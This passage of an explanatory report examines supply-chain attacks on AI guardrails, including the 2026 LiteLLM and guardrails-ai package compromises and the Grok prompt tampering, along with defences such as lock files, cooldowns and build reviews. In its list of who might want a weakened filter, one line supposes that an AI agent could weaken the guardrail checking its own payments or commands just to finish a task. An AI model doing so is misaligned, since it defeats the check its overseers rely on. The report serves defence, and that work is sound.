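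The customer can at least keep records. OpenAI's service returns an identifier, a model name and results that include an overall flag and a score for each category. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the categories and scores for logs and audit trails. If the customer stores the results with its own threshold and the version of its policy text, it can later work out whether a verdict changed because of a new score or a new setting. The logged model name is most useful if it is dated. To detect changes the name doesn't reveal, the customer can regularly send the same test messages and compare the results.

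When a guardrail relies on a general language model for its verdict, the model's provider can also change the default settings for randomness and reasoning length without any change in the customer's code, as Chenail-Larcher and colleagues point out. They recommend setting both explicitly wherever the service allows it. They also recommend sending all model calls through one shared component that accepts only fixed versions, so that a reviewer has a single place to look.

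### The Grok prompt changes

The clearest documented case of a behaviour change that escaped review involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted by VentureBeat, an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

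xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't explain who had made the change or how it got past the review. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" in its replies to users, but a chatbot's account of its owner's internal affairs is not evidence.

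*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes a similar change three months earlier, when an instruction in Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Users could already read the prompt, and xAI removed the instruction after some of them found it and posted about it. Babuschkin took this as proof that the system worked. It did expose the change, but only after the change had reached users, and it didn't prevent the one in May.

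An employee changed a prompt in February, and xAI's promise to stop employees from making unreviewed changes suggests the same cause in May. Neither incident involved a dependency, and the prompt contained instructions for a chatbot, not a guardrail. The incidents are still relevant because many guardrails also rely on prompts, and xAI's prompt was changed without review even though the company had a formal review process for prompts.

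There is little public evidence on whether the new measures worked. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI reversed changes to Grok's prompt after the bot gave racist answers, which suggests that a harmful prompt reached users again. Someone may have bypassed review a second time, or reviewers may have approved the prompt. Publishing prompts doesn't stop harmful ones from reaching users, but it lets outsiders look for the cause afterwards if the published text is the one in use.

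Natanzi and Tang recommend approval procedures, access controls, audit logs and a separation of duties for insiders with access to prompts and settings. With these controls, the employee at the shop who rewrites the classifier's policy text would not have permission to deploy it, and the live system would accept only text that a second employee had approved. A written rule requiring review is weaker because an employee can ignore it.

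## What did the 2026 compromises of AI packages do?

In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway library and of guardrails-ai, an open-source Python library for checking language model output. The malicious code stole passwords and keys, and some of it tried to spread to other packages and machines. It could also have changed a guardrail's verdicts, but the advisories and analyses of these attacks don't describe it doing so.

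### How LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials

Uploading a package to PyPI requires a credential, usually a long secret string of characters called a token. LiteLLM kept its token on CircleCI, a service that automatically runs a project's tests and builds its releases. LiteLLM also ran Trivy there, a free scanner that looks for known security flaws. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe three weaknesses in this arrangement.

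- LiteLLM hadn't fixed the version of Trivy, so its build system could install a new release that nobody there had looked at.
- Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step.
- Those secrets were permanent, so a thief could use them later from another computer.

Attackers had already compromised Trivy, LiteLLM's security scanner. When LiteLLM's build system ran the harmful version, the attackers apparently obtained the PyPI token. Dholakia and Jaff call this their current understanding, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the same route. LiteLLM had thus accepted new versions of Trivy without reading them, much as the shop does with `amount_tools`.

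The attackers uploaded their releases straight to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the main branch of the public repository.

### Two releases thirteen minutes apart

On 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists where the harmful code was in each version. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, gives the times and download counts.

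| | Version 1.82.7 | Version 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10:39 UTC | 10:52 UTC |
| Location of the harmful code | The main file of the gateway server | The same file, and a `.pth` file |
| When it ran | When a program imported the gateway | Whenever Python started |
| Downloads in the first 46 minutes | 14,532 | 32,464 |

According to FutureSearch, version 1.82.7 did not harm developers who used LiteLLM only to call models and never loaded the gateway. The official advisory, reprinted in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), warns more broadly that importing any part of the package ran the malicious code. FutureSearch's account better fits where the code was located, but an owner who isn't sure what a program imported is safer following the advisory.

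Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out that the malicious code in version 1.82.8 could run without an import. It would normally run the next time Python started, which on a build server may be within seconds of installation. FutureSearch says the code ran during installation, but that is probably a little too strong, because the Python process that runs pip has already started by the time pip unpacks the `.pth` file.

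The code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 could reach more guardrails than the code in 1.82.7. The 1.82.7 code ran inside the gateway, alongside the gateway's own guardrails. The 1.82.8 code ran in every Python program in the environment, so it would also have run alongside the shop's refund check if another tool had installed LiteLLM in the same environment as the check.

Both versions collected much the same data: cloud credentials, keys for logging in to servers, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then encrypted the data and sent it to the attackers. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together, it tried to install itself on every machine in it. It also left behind a program that contacted the attackers' server for further instructions.

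### A crash gives it away

FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug in the malware crashed a computer. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plug-in for the code editor Cursor had brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The `.pth` file started a second Python process to steal data. That process also ran the `.pth` file when it started, which launched another process, and so on until the computer crashed.

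*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, suggests that without the crash the malware could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. This is a guess, but the order of events gives it some support. Version 1.82.7, which lacked the `.pth` file that caused the crash, came out first, but FutureSearch identified it only after 1.82.8.

The published figures for the scale of the attack disagree:

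| Source | Time until quarantine | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably right, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. By its account, the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, no earlier than 11:58 UTC. FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, which would be before that first report. PyPI's longer period also explains most of the difference in downloads. News articles were still repeating the 40-minute figure in August. An owner who relied on it and checked only for installations before 11:25 would have missed more than half of the period in which PyPI was delivering the malware.

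Automated builds inflate these counts, so they don't give the number of victims. But they do show how many installations take whatever is newest. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 1,700 installations a minute:

> 119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 a minute
> 783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46 per cent

PyPI rounds this to between 40 and 50 per cent. FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that name LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88 per cent) had a version condition that allowed the malicious releases. Most of them gave only a minimum version. Another 383 had a maximum that was too high to help, as the shop's line for `amount_tools` does.

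In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed about 2,500 organisations. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* reports that CloudSEK had reconstructed these figures and cautioned that they need independent checking. Hudson Rock, another security company, provided firmer evidence that the theft succeeded. It analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

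### The guardrails-ai release

In the second case, an attacker published a malicious version (0.10.1) of the guardrail library guardrails-ai on PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026. Security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to the maintainers' account on GitHub, *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

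Gurucul, which sells security monitoring software, compares the malicious release with the previous one in *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*. It found about 15 new lines in the package's initialisation file, which runs on import, and no changes to other files. On Linux, the new lines downloaded and started a second program. The download address imitated the name of TanStack, a JavaScript project affected by the same campaign.

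OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) describes the second program as a worm, malware that spreads by itself. It stole credentials, used them to get into every package they gave access to, and tried to stay on the machine. OSV attributes it to TeamPCP, the group that ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* also names as responsible for the March attack. The same campaign released malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on its effects.

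The attacker again got in through a stolen credential, this time an employee's GitHub access token, according to Gurucul, which cites the project's own advisory. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the project's repositories. These jobs exposed the secrets needed for publishing, which let the attacker upload version 0.10.1.

The flaw, CVE-2026-45758, has a severity of 9.6 out of 10. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), the attacker needs no account on the victim's machine, but the victim has to install the package. The advisory rates the possible damage to secrecy, to the integrity of data and programs, and to availability as high. These ratings describe what the flaw would allow, so the high integrity rating doesn't show that the attacker altered anything.

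The same record contains an error. Its text describes version 0.10.0 as safe, but its list of affected versions includes 0.10.0 and everything before it. A scanner that reads only the list would flag 0.10.0, the version the maintainers told people to go back to. NVD gives 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as the safe versions.

The maintainers also checked for leaked user data. They saw no requests from the malicious version to their own infrastructure and found no evidence in their logs that anyone had extracted user data through their systems. This is reassuring for customers of their hosted services, but it doesn't rule out theft from machines that ran 0.10.1. The malware contacted the attackers' servers, so the maintainers' logs would not have recorded such a theft.

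### LiteLLM again in October

On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections, which include signed images and a publishing account tied to one office laptop.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to a master key that the company had placed in a public repository in May. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the company noticed and removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself. In October, an attacker used it to enter an internal tool and gain access to LiteLLM's repositories.

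The attacker obtained the GitHub credentials of three engineers. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. LiteLLM required a second person's approval, but this did not help because the attacker controlled both accounts. The resulting packages were signed, and the source code published for version 1.107.0 was clean.

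TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security companies detected the October attack within six minutes. The package still stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. The official Docker images had been safe in March because they used fixed versions of their dependencies, but in October the attackers replaced the images as well.

### Did the malware change any verdicts?

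None of these advisories and analyses mentions a guardrail that began to allow what it used to block, or the reverse. The package files also give no sign of such a change. Gurucul's comparison means that the checks in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 were the same on disk as those in 0.10.0. TecnoAndroid reports that the October attackers added start-up files to LiteLLM but did not change the application's own code.

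This evidence is weaker than it looks because the malware in all three attacks could fetch more code from the attackers' servers. Gurucul points out that the attacker could replace the second program at any time without publishing a new package. Different victims could therefore have received different code, and comparing package files would not reveal those differences or a runtime patch.

It also isn't clear whether anyone checked for changed guardrails. The guardrails-ai advisory tells users to return to version 0.10.0, replace their credentials and check their GitHub accounts for unauthorised jobs. A team could do this without sending its guardrail a test request. The March advisory that Schaumann reprints goes further, recommending a review of the affected environment for unexpected modifications. That review could uncover a changed guardrail if it covered the guardrail's settings.

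### Could it have changed them?

The argument that the guardrails-ai malware could have altered a guardrail has two premises:

1. The malicious code ran with the guardrail's own privileges.
2. Those privileges are enough to change what the guardrail does.

The first premise is well supported. Safety's *PyPI*, a vulnerability database entry, states that the malware could act with the privileges of the process that installed or imported the package. The 15 added lines ran inside the importing process, where the library's checks also run. The downloaded program ran as a separate process, presumably under the same user account.

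The second premise depends more on how the owner has set up the system. Code inside the process can make a name such as `check_action` refer to another function, as the faulty tracer did by accident. A separate process can't do this by simple assignment, but it could edit the guardrail's files or settings if its user account has write access to them. The edit would take effect when the program next started. A server that doesn't let programs write to their own files would prevent such edits, but not reassignment inside the process. If the guardrail ran on another machine, malicious code in the agent's process couldn't reach it, but could stop the agent from calling it.

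The malware could therefore have altered a guardrail on any Linux machine where a program imported version 0.10.1 and used the guardrail in the same process, without needing any further flaw. The number of such machines is unknown, and the argument establishes only that the attackers had the means to alter guardrails.

### Who would want a weaker guardrail?

The attackers had little motive to weaken guardrails. A stolen cloud key works from anywhere, and the thief can use or sell it the same day. In the October attack, according to Martin, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. Stolen publishing tokens also let a worm infect more packages. A weakened refund check benefits only someone who then asks that shop for a refund. Because every company's guardrail is different, an attacker who wants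 to hit thousands of companies with the same code will steal keys instead.

This reply explains the known attacks well. It is less convincing for an attacker with one target in mind. The malicious dependency in event-stream attacked only the users of a single wallet application, so attackers do sometimes tailor a popular package to one victim. Several kinds of attacker might want a quietly weakened filter:

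- A fraudster with accounts at the shop could collect twenty refunds of 900 dollars, or 18,000 dollars, before the accounts department noticed.
- A spy might want a company's chatbot to stop removing confidential details from its answers.
- Someone who plans to trick an agent with a planted document would have an easier time if the input check no longer worked.
- An AI agent whose own payments or commands the filter checks could weaken it merely to finish a task.

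All of them would want the guardrail to keep working for everyone else. Malware that did this would not crash computers or send an archive of passwords across the network, so it would be harder to find than the code in the known attacks. The lack of reported cases is therefore better evidence about mass theft than about attacks on a single company.

Stolen credentials can also let an attacker change guardrails. The March and October malware searched environment variables, where companies often keep a gateway's master key. Anyone with that key can log in to LiteLLM's dashboard as an administrator and edit the guardrails, even months after the company has removed the malicious package. ITPro quotes CloudSEK's warning that activity through valid credentials is much harder for security teams to detect. An edit made in the dashboard would look like an ordinary settings change by an administrator.

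## Which controls keep unreviewed packages away from a guardrail?

The shop can't decide who publishes new versions of `amount_tools` or how well those people guard their passwords. It can decide which packages its own servers install. The usual controls each work at a different step of a package's path to the server:

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| A programmer or coding agent adds a package | Few dependencies |
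| The installer picks a version | Lock file, waiting period |
| The installer downloads the archive | Hash check, internal registry |
| The installer unpacks the archive | Install scripts turned off |
| The team moves to a new version | Records of who reviewed it |
| Someone discovers that a version is harmful | Software bill of materials |

### Few dependencies

The refund check needs `amount_tools` only because the model writes amounts as text. If the refund tool accepted only whole numbers of cents, 1,200 dollars would arrive as 120000. The check could then compare two numbers directly, and no parser update could change its result. The shop could also install the charting package in a separate environment from the refund check.

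Small helper libraries are the best candidates for removal. A home-made replacement for an encryption library, or for the software that loads a classifier, would probably have more faults than the original and no other users to report them.

### Lock files and hash checks

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, called a hash. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "abc" starts with `ba7816bf`, and the hash of "abcd" starts with `88d4266f`. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one.

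For Python, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends listing exact versions with their hashes and running pip with the option `--require-hashes`. The shop's line for its parser would look like this:

```
amount_tools==2.1.4 --hash=sha256:<64 characters>
```

pip downloads the archive for version 2.1.4, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash in the line. If the two differ, pip stops with an error. With this option, pip also rejects any transitive package that has no hash in the file.

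| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps the 2.1.4 archive on a mirror for another file | The hashes differ and pip stops |
| Version 2.2.0 comes out | pip still installs 2.1.4 |
| Version 2.1.4 already misread commas when the shop locked it | The hashes match and pip installs the faulty parser |
| The shop refreshes its lock file while a harmful 2.2.0 is the newest version | The lock file takes in the harmful archive's hash, and later checks confirm it |

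A matching hash therefore means only that the file is the same as before, and that file may be a bad one. The last row could easily have happened with guardrails-ai. If a company's nightly job had refreshed its lock files in the two hours before researchers identified version 0.10.1, it would have recorded the malware's correct hash. After PyPI withdrew the file, new downloads would have failed, but cached copies would still have passed the hash check.

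Lock files are still a large improvement over version ranges, because the code changes only when someone refreshes the file. They can protect agent skills too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script named a package without a version. At the time of review, the package was harmless or didn't exist. Someone could later publish a harmful version, and the script would fetch it on the next run even though the skill's own files hadn't changed. A lock file would have kept the script on the version that existed at the review, or made it obvious that the package was missing.

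Python's standard installer, pip, was late to support lock files. According to bitecode.dev's *What's up Python?* (2026), pip 26.1 added experimental support for `pylock.toml`, a standard format that different Python tools can share. Other installers, such as uv and Poetry, already had their own formats.

### An internal registry of approved packages

An internal registry is a company's own package server, which holds only the versions that someone at the company has approved. If the company's computers can download packages only from this registry, a new release on PyPI has no effect on them until an employee copies it there.

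This also helps when a coding agent asks for the wrong package, because the agent gets an error for any name that isn't on the approved list, even if a stranger has registered that name publicly. Public registries offer weaker protection. Churilov found that 13 of the npm names suggested by the models led to harmless placeholders that npm had put up after removing malware. npm can only replace a package this way once it knows the package is harmful.

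A company's stored copies of packages are useful when a public registry blocks a whole project. While PyPI had guardrails-ai quarantined, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) advised users to install the safe version, 0.10.0, from GitHub. A company with its own copy of 0.10.0 could have kept installing the file it had already checked.

The same storage can preserve malware. Boychenko warned that companies might still have the Solana key-stealing packages in their internal caches, and that later builds would fetch them from there. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major mirrors of PyPI, which copy its contents for other users. Whoever runs an internal registry has to track public removals and delete the same packages from it.

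The installer's settings can also undo the protection. If the shop adds its internal registry to pip as an extra source and leaves PyPI in place, pip checks both and normally installs the highest version, even if that version comes from PyPI. To prevent this, the internal registry has to replace PyPI in the settings.

Approval takes time, and it adds little protection if an employee approves every request without checking it. The shop could reasonably be strict about the dozen packages in its guardrail's environment and more relaxed about the hundreds that its website uses.

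### Turning off install scripts

npm used to run scripts from a package during installation, before the user's program had imported anything. Attackers relied on this heavily. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, attackers used install scripts on 17 June 2026 in a campaign that affected 57 packages of Mastra, a JavaScript framework for building AI agents.

Some installers have since stopped running dependencies' scripts by default. pnpm made the change in January 2025, and npm followed with version 12, released on 8 July 2026 (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). Under npm 12, a project must name the packages whose scripts may run (GitHub, 2026, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*). The block also stops native code from compiling automatically, so some legitimate packages won't work until their users approve them.

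Turning off scripts blocks only one of the ways a package can run code. Before npm version 12, a dependency fetched with Git could include a settings file that made npm run another program in place of Git, even when npm was set to ignore scripts, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). npm added an option to refuse dependencies fetched with Git.

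The control would also not have stopped the harmful Python releases of guardrails-ai and LiteLLM, because their code ran on import or at Python's start-up, after installation. Python's usual package format, the wheel, has no install scripts. pip runs a package's own code during installation only when it builds the package from source, and a company can configure pip to accept only wheels.

### A three-day wait, worked with real dates

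A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes an installer or update tool ignore releases younger than a set age. It relies on someone else finding a harmful release before the time is up. With a three-day wait, three attacks on Python users would have gone as follows:

| Harmful release | Published | Discovery | When the wait ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 24 March 2026 | The same day | 27 March 2026 | PyPI has already withdrawn it |
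| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | 11 May 2026, about 6 p.m. Pacific | About two hours later | 14 May 2026, about 6 p.m. Pacific | PyPI has already withdrawn it |
| semantic-types 0.1.5 | 26 January 2025 | Public report on 29 May 2025 | 29 January 2025 | The installer accepts it |

The key-stealing code in semantic-types was available for 123 days before Boychenko's public report:

> 5 days in January + 28 in February + 31 in March + 30 in April + 29 in May = 123 days

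A four-month wait would have ended on 26 May, three days too early. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI even longer, from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. No company could wait that long for every update.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has the best figures on fast attacks. It reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers published releases with stolen credentials. The 41 harmful releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. The longest known case lasted 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have kept out the same 40.

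The method probably works less well than these numbers indicate, because Santos-Grueiro could include only attacks that someone had noticed and written about. The sample also leaves out attackers who publish their own packages, as the publisher of semantic-types did. The result applies to hijacked packages, as in the attacks on guardrails-ai and LiteLLM. For those, a short wait is one of the easiest effective controls.

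*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that companies that wait to install a new release are relying on others to install it first and be harmed. The March LiteLLM malware supports this objection to some extent. It was discovered because it crashed a user's computer, and if everyone had waited three days, the crash would have come three days later. But security companies also scan new releases without installing them in a real product, and security researchers found the guardrails-ai release. The objection becomes weaker as such scanners account for more of the detection.

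Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting gives people time to examine a release but is no reason to trust it. It recommends a filter that holds back only suspicious releases. Sonatype sells such a filter, but its point about trust is sound, because an old release may still be unexamined.

### Adoption, and settings that cancel the delay

Waiting periods spread quickly after the npm attacks of autumn 2025. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm among the JavaScript installers that support waiting periods, and uv, pip and Poetry among the Python ones.

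Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has offered a waiting period, or cooldown, since July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) measured how many projects use it in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. By 30 April 2026, 135 of 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot (9.2 per cent) had set a cooldown, most often for seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a stated reason. In 43 cases, teams set the cooldown in response to a warning from an automated checker.

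That adoption figure is out of date. Dependabot began to wait three days by default in July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that three days is long enough for most short-lived attacks to end, without delaying ordinary updates more than necessary.

Dependabot's delay covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. If a programmer runs pip by hand, pip installs the newest compatible version unless it has its own delay, so the shop has to set both.

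Some waiting periods also let new releases through. Santos-Grueiro explains that pnpm 11 waits one day by default but accepts a younger release if no older one fits the project's version range. In recent versions, the delay is strict if a team sets it explicitly. Bundler, the Ruby installer, doesn't apply its delay to versions already in the lock file. If a colleague without a waiting period updates that file, everyone else installs the new release immediately.

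Mistakes in the settings are easy to make:

- npm counts the delay in days and pnpm in minutes, as the examples from Datadog Security Labs show. A programmer who copied the number 7 from npm's settings to pnpm's would get a delay of seven minutes.
- Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written `default: 4` where Dependabot expects `default-days: 4`. Dependabot ignored the line and delayed nothing.
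- For GitHub Actions, the building blocks of automated jobs on GitHub, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying commit. A release published yesterday from a commit 100 days old passes a seven-day wait.

### What does the delay cost in security fixes?

If a new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a three-day wait leaves the shop exposed for three more days. Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot proposes an update immediately when a published advisory describes a flaw in the installed version. Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, lifts its delay automatically in that case, while other installers need someone to add an exception by hand.

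These exceptions depend on an advisory, but *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that about 83 per cent of vulnerabilities in npm packages had a fix before the advisory came out, and that maintainers often publish such fixes without labelling them. The waiting period delays an unlabelled fix like any other release.

Suppose `amount_tools` 2.2.0 quietly repairs a flaw on 1 June:

| What happens next | Effect of a three-day wait |
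|---|---|
| The advisory appears on 10 June | The shop has had the fix since 4 June |
| The advisory appears on 2 June | The exception applies, and the shop gets the fix one day late |
| Attackers compare 2.1.4 with 2.2.0, find the flaw on 2 June and use it before any advisory | The shop is exposed until 4 June |

Only the last case is really harmful, and it requires attackers who study updates quickly. Such attackers exist, and AI tools speed up their work. But a team without a waiting period would have to install every update within a day to be safe from them, and few teams do. For most of a guardrail's packages, a three-day wait with an exception for advisories seems a good compromise. A seven-day wait would have stopped no more of the releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample than a three-day wait, and it would make the last case worse.

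Tanaka and colleagues found only five cases in which teams permanently exempted particular packages. The exempted packages included cryptographic libraries, for which the maintainers wanted fixes fast, and packages from the project's own organisation. A guardrail's owner should be careful about exempting cryptographic libraries, because a hijacked one would reach the servers immediately and run with the same access as any other library in the process.

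### Shared records of who reviewed which version

The controls described so far delay or freeze packages without anyone reading them. Reading every update is too much work for one company, but several companies can divide it. In 2022, Mozilla released cargo-vet, a tool that records such reviews for Rust packages. After a developer reads a package, the project stores a short entry with the reviewer's name, the version and the standard the reviewer applied.

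A reviewer can also cover only the difference between two versions. If `amount_tools` were a Rust library, the entry might be:

```toml
[[audits.amount_tools]]
who = "A. Reviewer <reviewer@shop.example>"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
delta = "2.1.4 -> 2.2.0"
```

This entry and an earlier review of all of 2.1.4 together cover 2.2.0. A project can import the records of organisations it trusts, and Mozilla and Google publish theirs. On each run, cargo-vet checks the project's dependencies, including transitive ones, and fails if any has neither a review nor an exemption. When a project first adopts the tool, its existing packages are exempt, so the check passes on the first day and the team can review them gradually.

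The library's users do the review themselves, so it doesn't depend on whether the maintainers check each other's work. They review the published package, which is the code that will run. The review's value depends on how careful the reviewer is, and even a careful reviewer can miss a well-hidden harmful change.

The protection a review gives also depends on the standard reviewers apply. cargo-vet's "safe to deploy" means roughly that the package won't create a serious security hole in a live product, so a reviewer could honestly approve a parser that reads "1,200" as 1.2. Projects can define further standards, so a guardrail's owner could ask reviewers to confirm how a parser treats commas, or that a package doesn't replace other packages' functions.

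Python and JavaScript have no equally established system, but a team can keep a similar file by hand for the few packages its guardrail loads.

### Detecting or rebuilding suspect packages

Automated detectors make many of the discoveries that waiting periods rely on. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* describes PyGuard, a detector for PyPI. Over three months, PyGuard flagged 233 of 8,249 new packages as malicious. After checking the results by hand, its developers reported 219 packages that were missing from two large vulnerability databases. PyPI's staff confirmed and removed all 219, which together had 39,420 downloads.

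The result shows that PyPI hosts a good deal of unlisted malware, but not how much PyGuard missed, because nobody knows the true total. The trial also covered new packages, while guardrails-ai and LiteLLM were established packages whose next version was harmful.

Lexo, the system by Lamprou and colleagues, doesn't try to decide whether a package is malicious. It writes a replacement:

1. A language model reads the original function and suggests inputs that should exercise as much of it as possible.
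2. Lexo runs the original on these inputs in an isolated environment and records the outputs.
3. A separate model call receives only the inputs and outputs, never the original code, and writes a new function that produces the same results.
4. Lexo tests the new function against the recorded examples and the original developers' tests, and discards it if it still fails after three revisions.

Code that secretly sends data elsewhere leaves no trace in the recorded outputs, so the new version that Lexo writes from them normally lacks it. Lamprou and colleagues tried Lexo on ten libraries with harmful code, some from real attacks and some invented, and it removed the harmful behaviour from all of them. One was the dependency that stole Bitcoin through event-stream, for which Lexo's 13 examples ran 74 per cent of the code without triggering the theft.

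Lexo also rebuilt 86 of 147 harmless libraries correctly with GPT-5 mini, compared with 59 with GPT-4o and 3 with the small model Mistral 7B. On average, a rebuild took about half an hour and cost less than ten cents. Most of the libraries were tiny, such as one that tests whether a number is odd. Lexo does not accept functions that read files, use the network, depend on the time or return other functions, so it can't rebuild gateways like LiteLLM or most software for loading models.

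`parse_amount` is a small, self-contained function of the kind Lexo handles well. But Lexo treats a package's visible results as correct. If the original reads "1,200" as 1.2 and that amount is among the examples, the replacement will do the same. Lexo protects against hidden side effects, but not against wrong results like this one, which can also make a guardrail fail. To catch them, the shop needs tests with amounts whose correct values it already knows.

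### Inventories of software and models

A software bill of materials is an inventory that usually gives each component's version, supplier, hash and dependencies. It is most useful after an attack. On the morning of 12 May, a company with a current inventory for each server could have searched them all for guardrails-ai 0.10.1 in minutes, instead of inspecting the servers one by one while the thieves were already using the stolen keys.

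The inventory wouldn't have kept the package out. A tool that built one on the evening of 11 May would have listed 0.10.1 with its correct hash, like any other component. Someone has to learn that the version is harmful, search the inventory for it and act.

Automatic searches also depend on the vulnerability database. The OSV record of the guardrails-ai advisory is dated 19 May, eight days after the attack. The maintainers must have written the advisory earlier, because its text refers to 13 May as a future date. A company that only checked its inventories against that record would have found out about a week late. This record lists the affected version correctly, unlike OSV's other record of the attack, so the search result also depends on which record the company's scanner uses.

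The two main inventory formats now cover AI models. CycloneDX added them in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX in version 3.0 in 2024. An entry can describe a model's origin, its training data and the model it was built from. For the shop's classifier, the most useful details would be the exact commit on Hugging Face and the hashes of the weights, tokenizer and template. If a supplier announced that one set of weights was faulty, the shop could find every server that used it. For a hosted moderation service, the shop can list only the model name the provider gives.

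### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the three main texts with legal force. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and covers software that companies sell in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must take due care that third-party components, including free ones, don't weaken their product's security, and must keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

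A company that sells a guardrail product in the EU is therefore responsible for the libraries inside it. The shop doesn't have this duty for its refund check, because it uses the check only internally and doesn't sell it. The required inventory could also leave out semantic-types, which reached most of its victims as a transitive dependency.

In July 2024, the US standards institute NIST published SP 800-218A, voluntary guidance on secure development for generative AI that extends its general advice on software. NIST asks organisations to verify the integrity, origin and security of external models, datasets and configuration settings before using them, and to scan and test acquired models.

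OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025), which is also voluntary, lists risks and recommended defences. Its fourth entry covers the supply chain, including tools, prompts and other agents that an agent loads while it runs. The defences include allowlists, pinned versions and inventories that cover AI components. To follow this, the shop would treat the classifier's prompt and the coding agent's skills as dependencies that need the same approval as `amount_tools`.

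## What do signatures and build attestations prove?

A hash in the shop's lock file confirms that an archive of `amount_tools` is the same file the shop locked earlier. It doesn't show who made the file or whether it was built from the maintainers' public source code. Signatures and build attestations can show both. They don't show that the code is harmless, and in May 2026 attackers obtained valid attestations for malware.

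### From a hash to a source commit

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a short code from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code fits both the key and the file. The check fails if even one byte of the file has been changed, but it doesn't show whose key it is, so the user still has to find that out.

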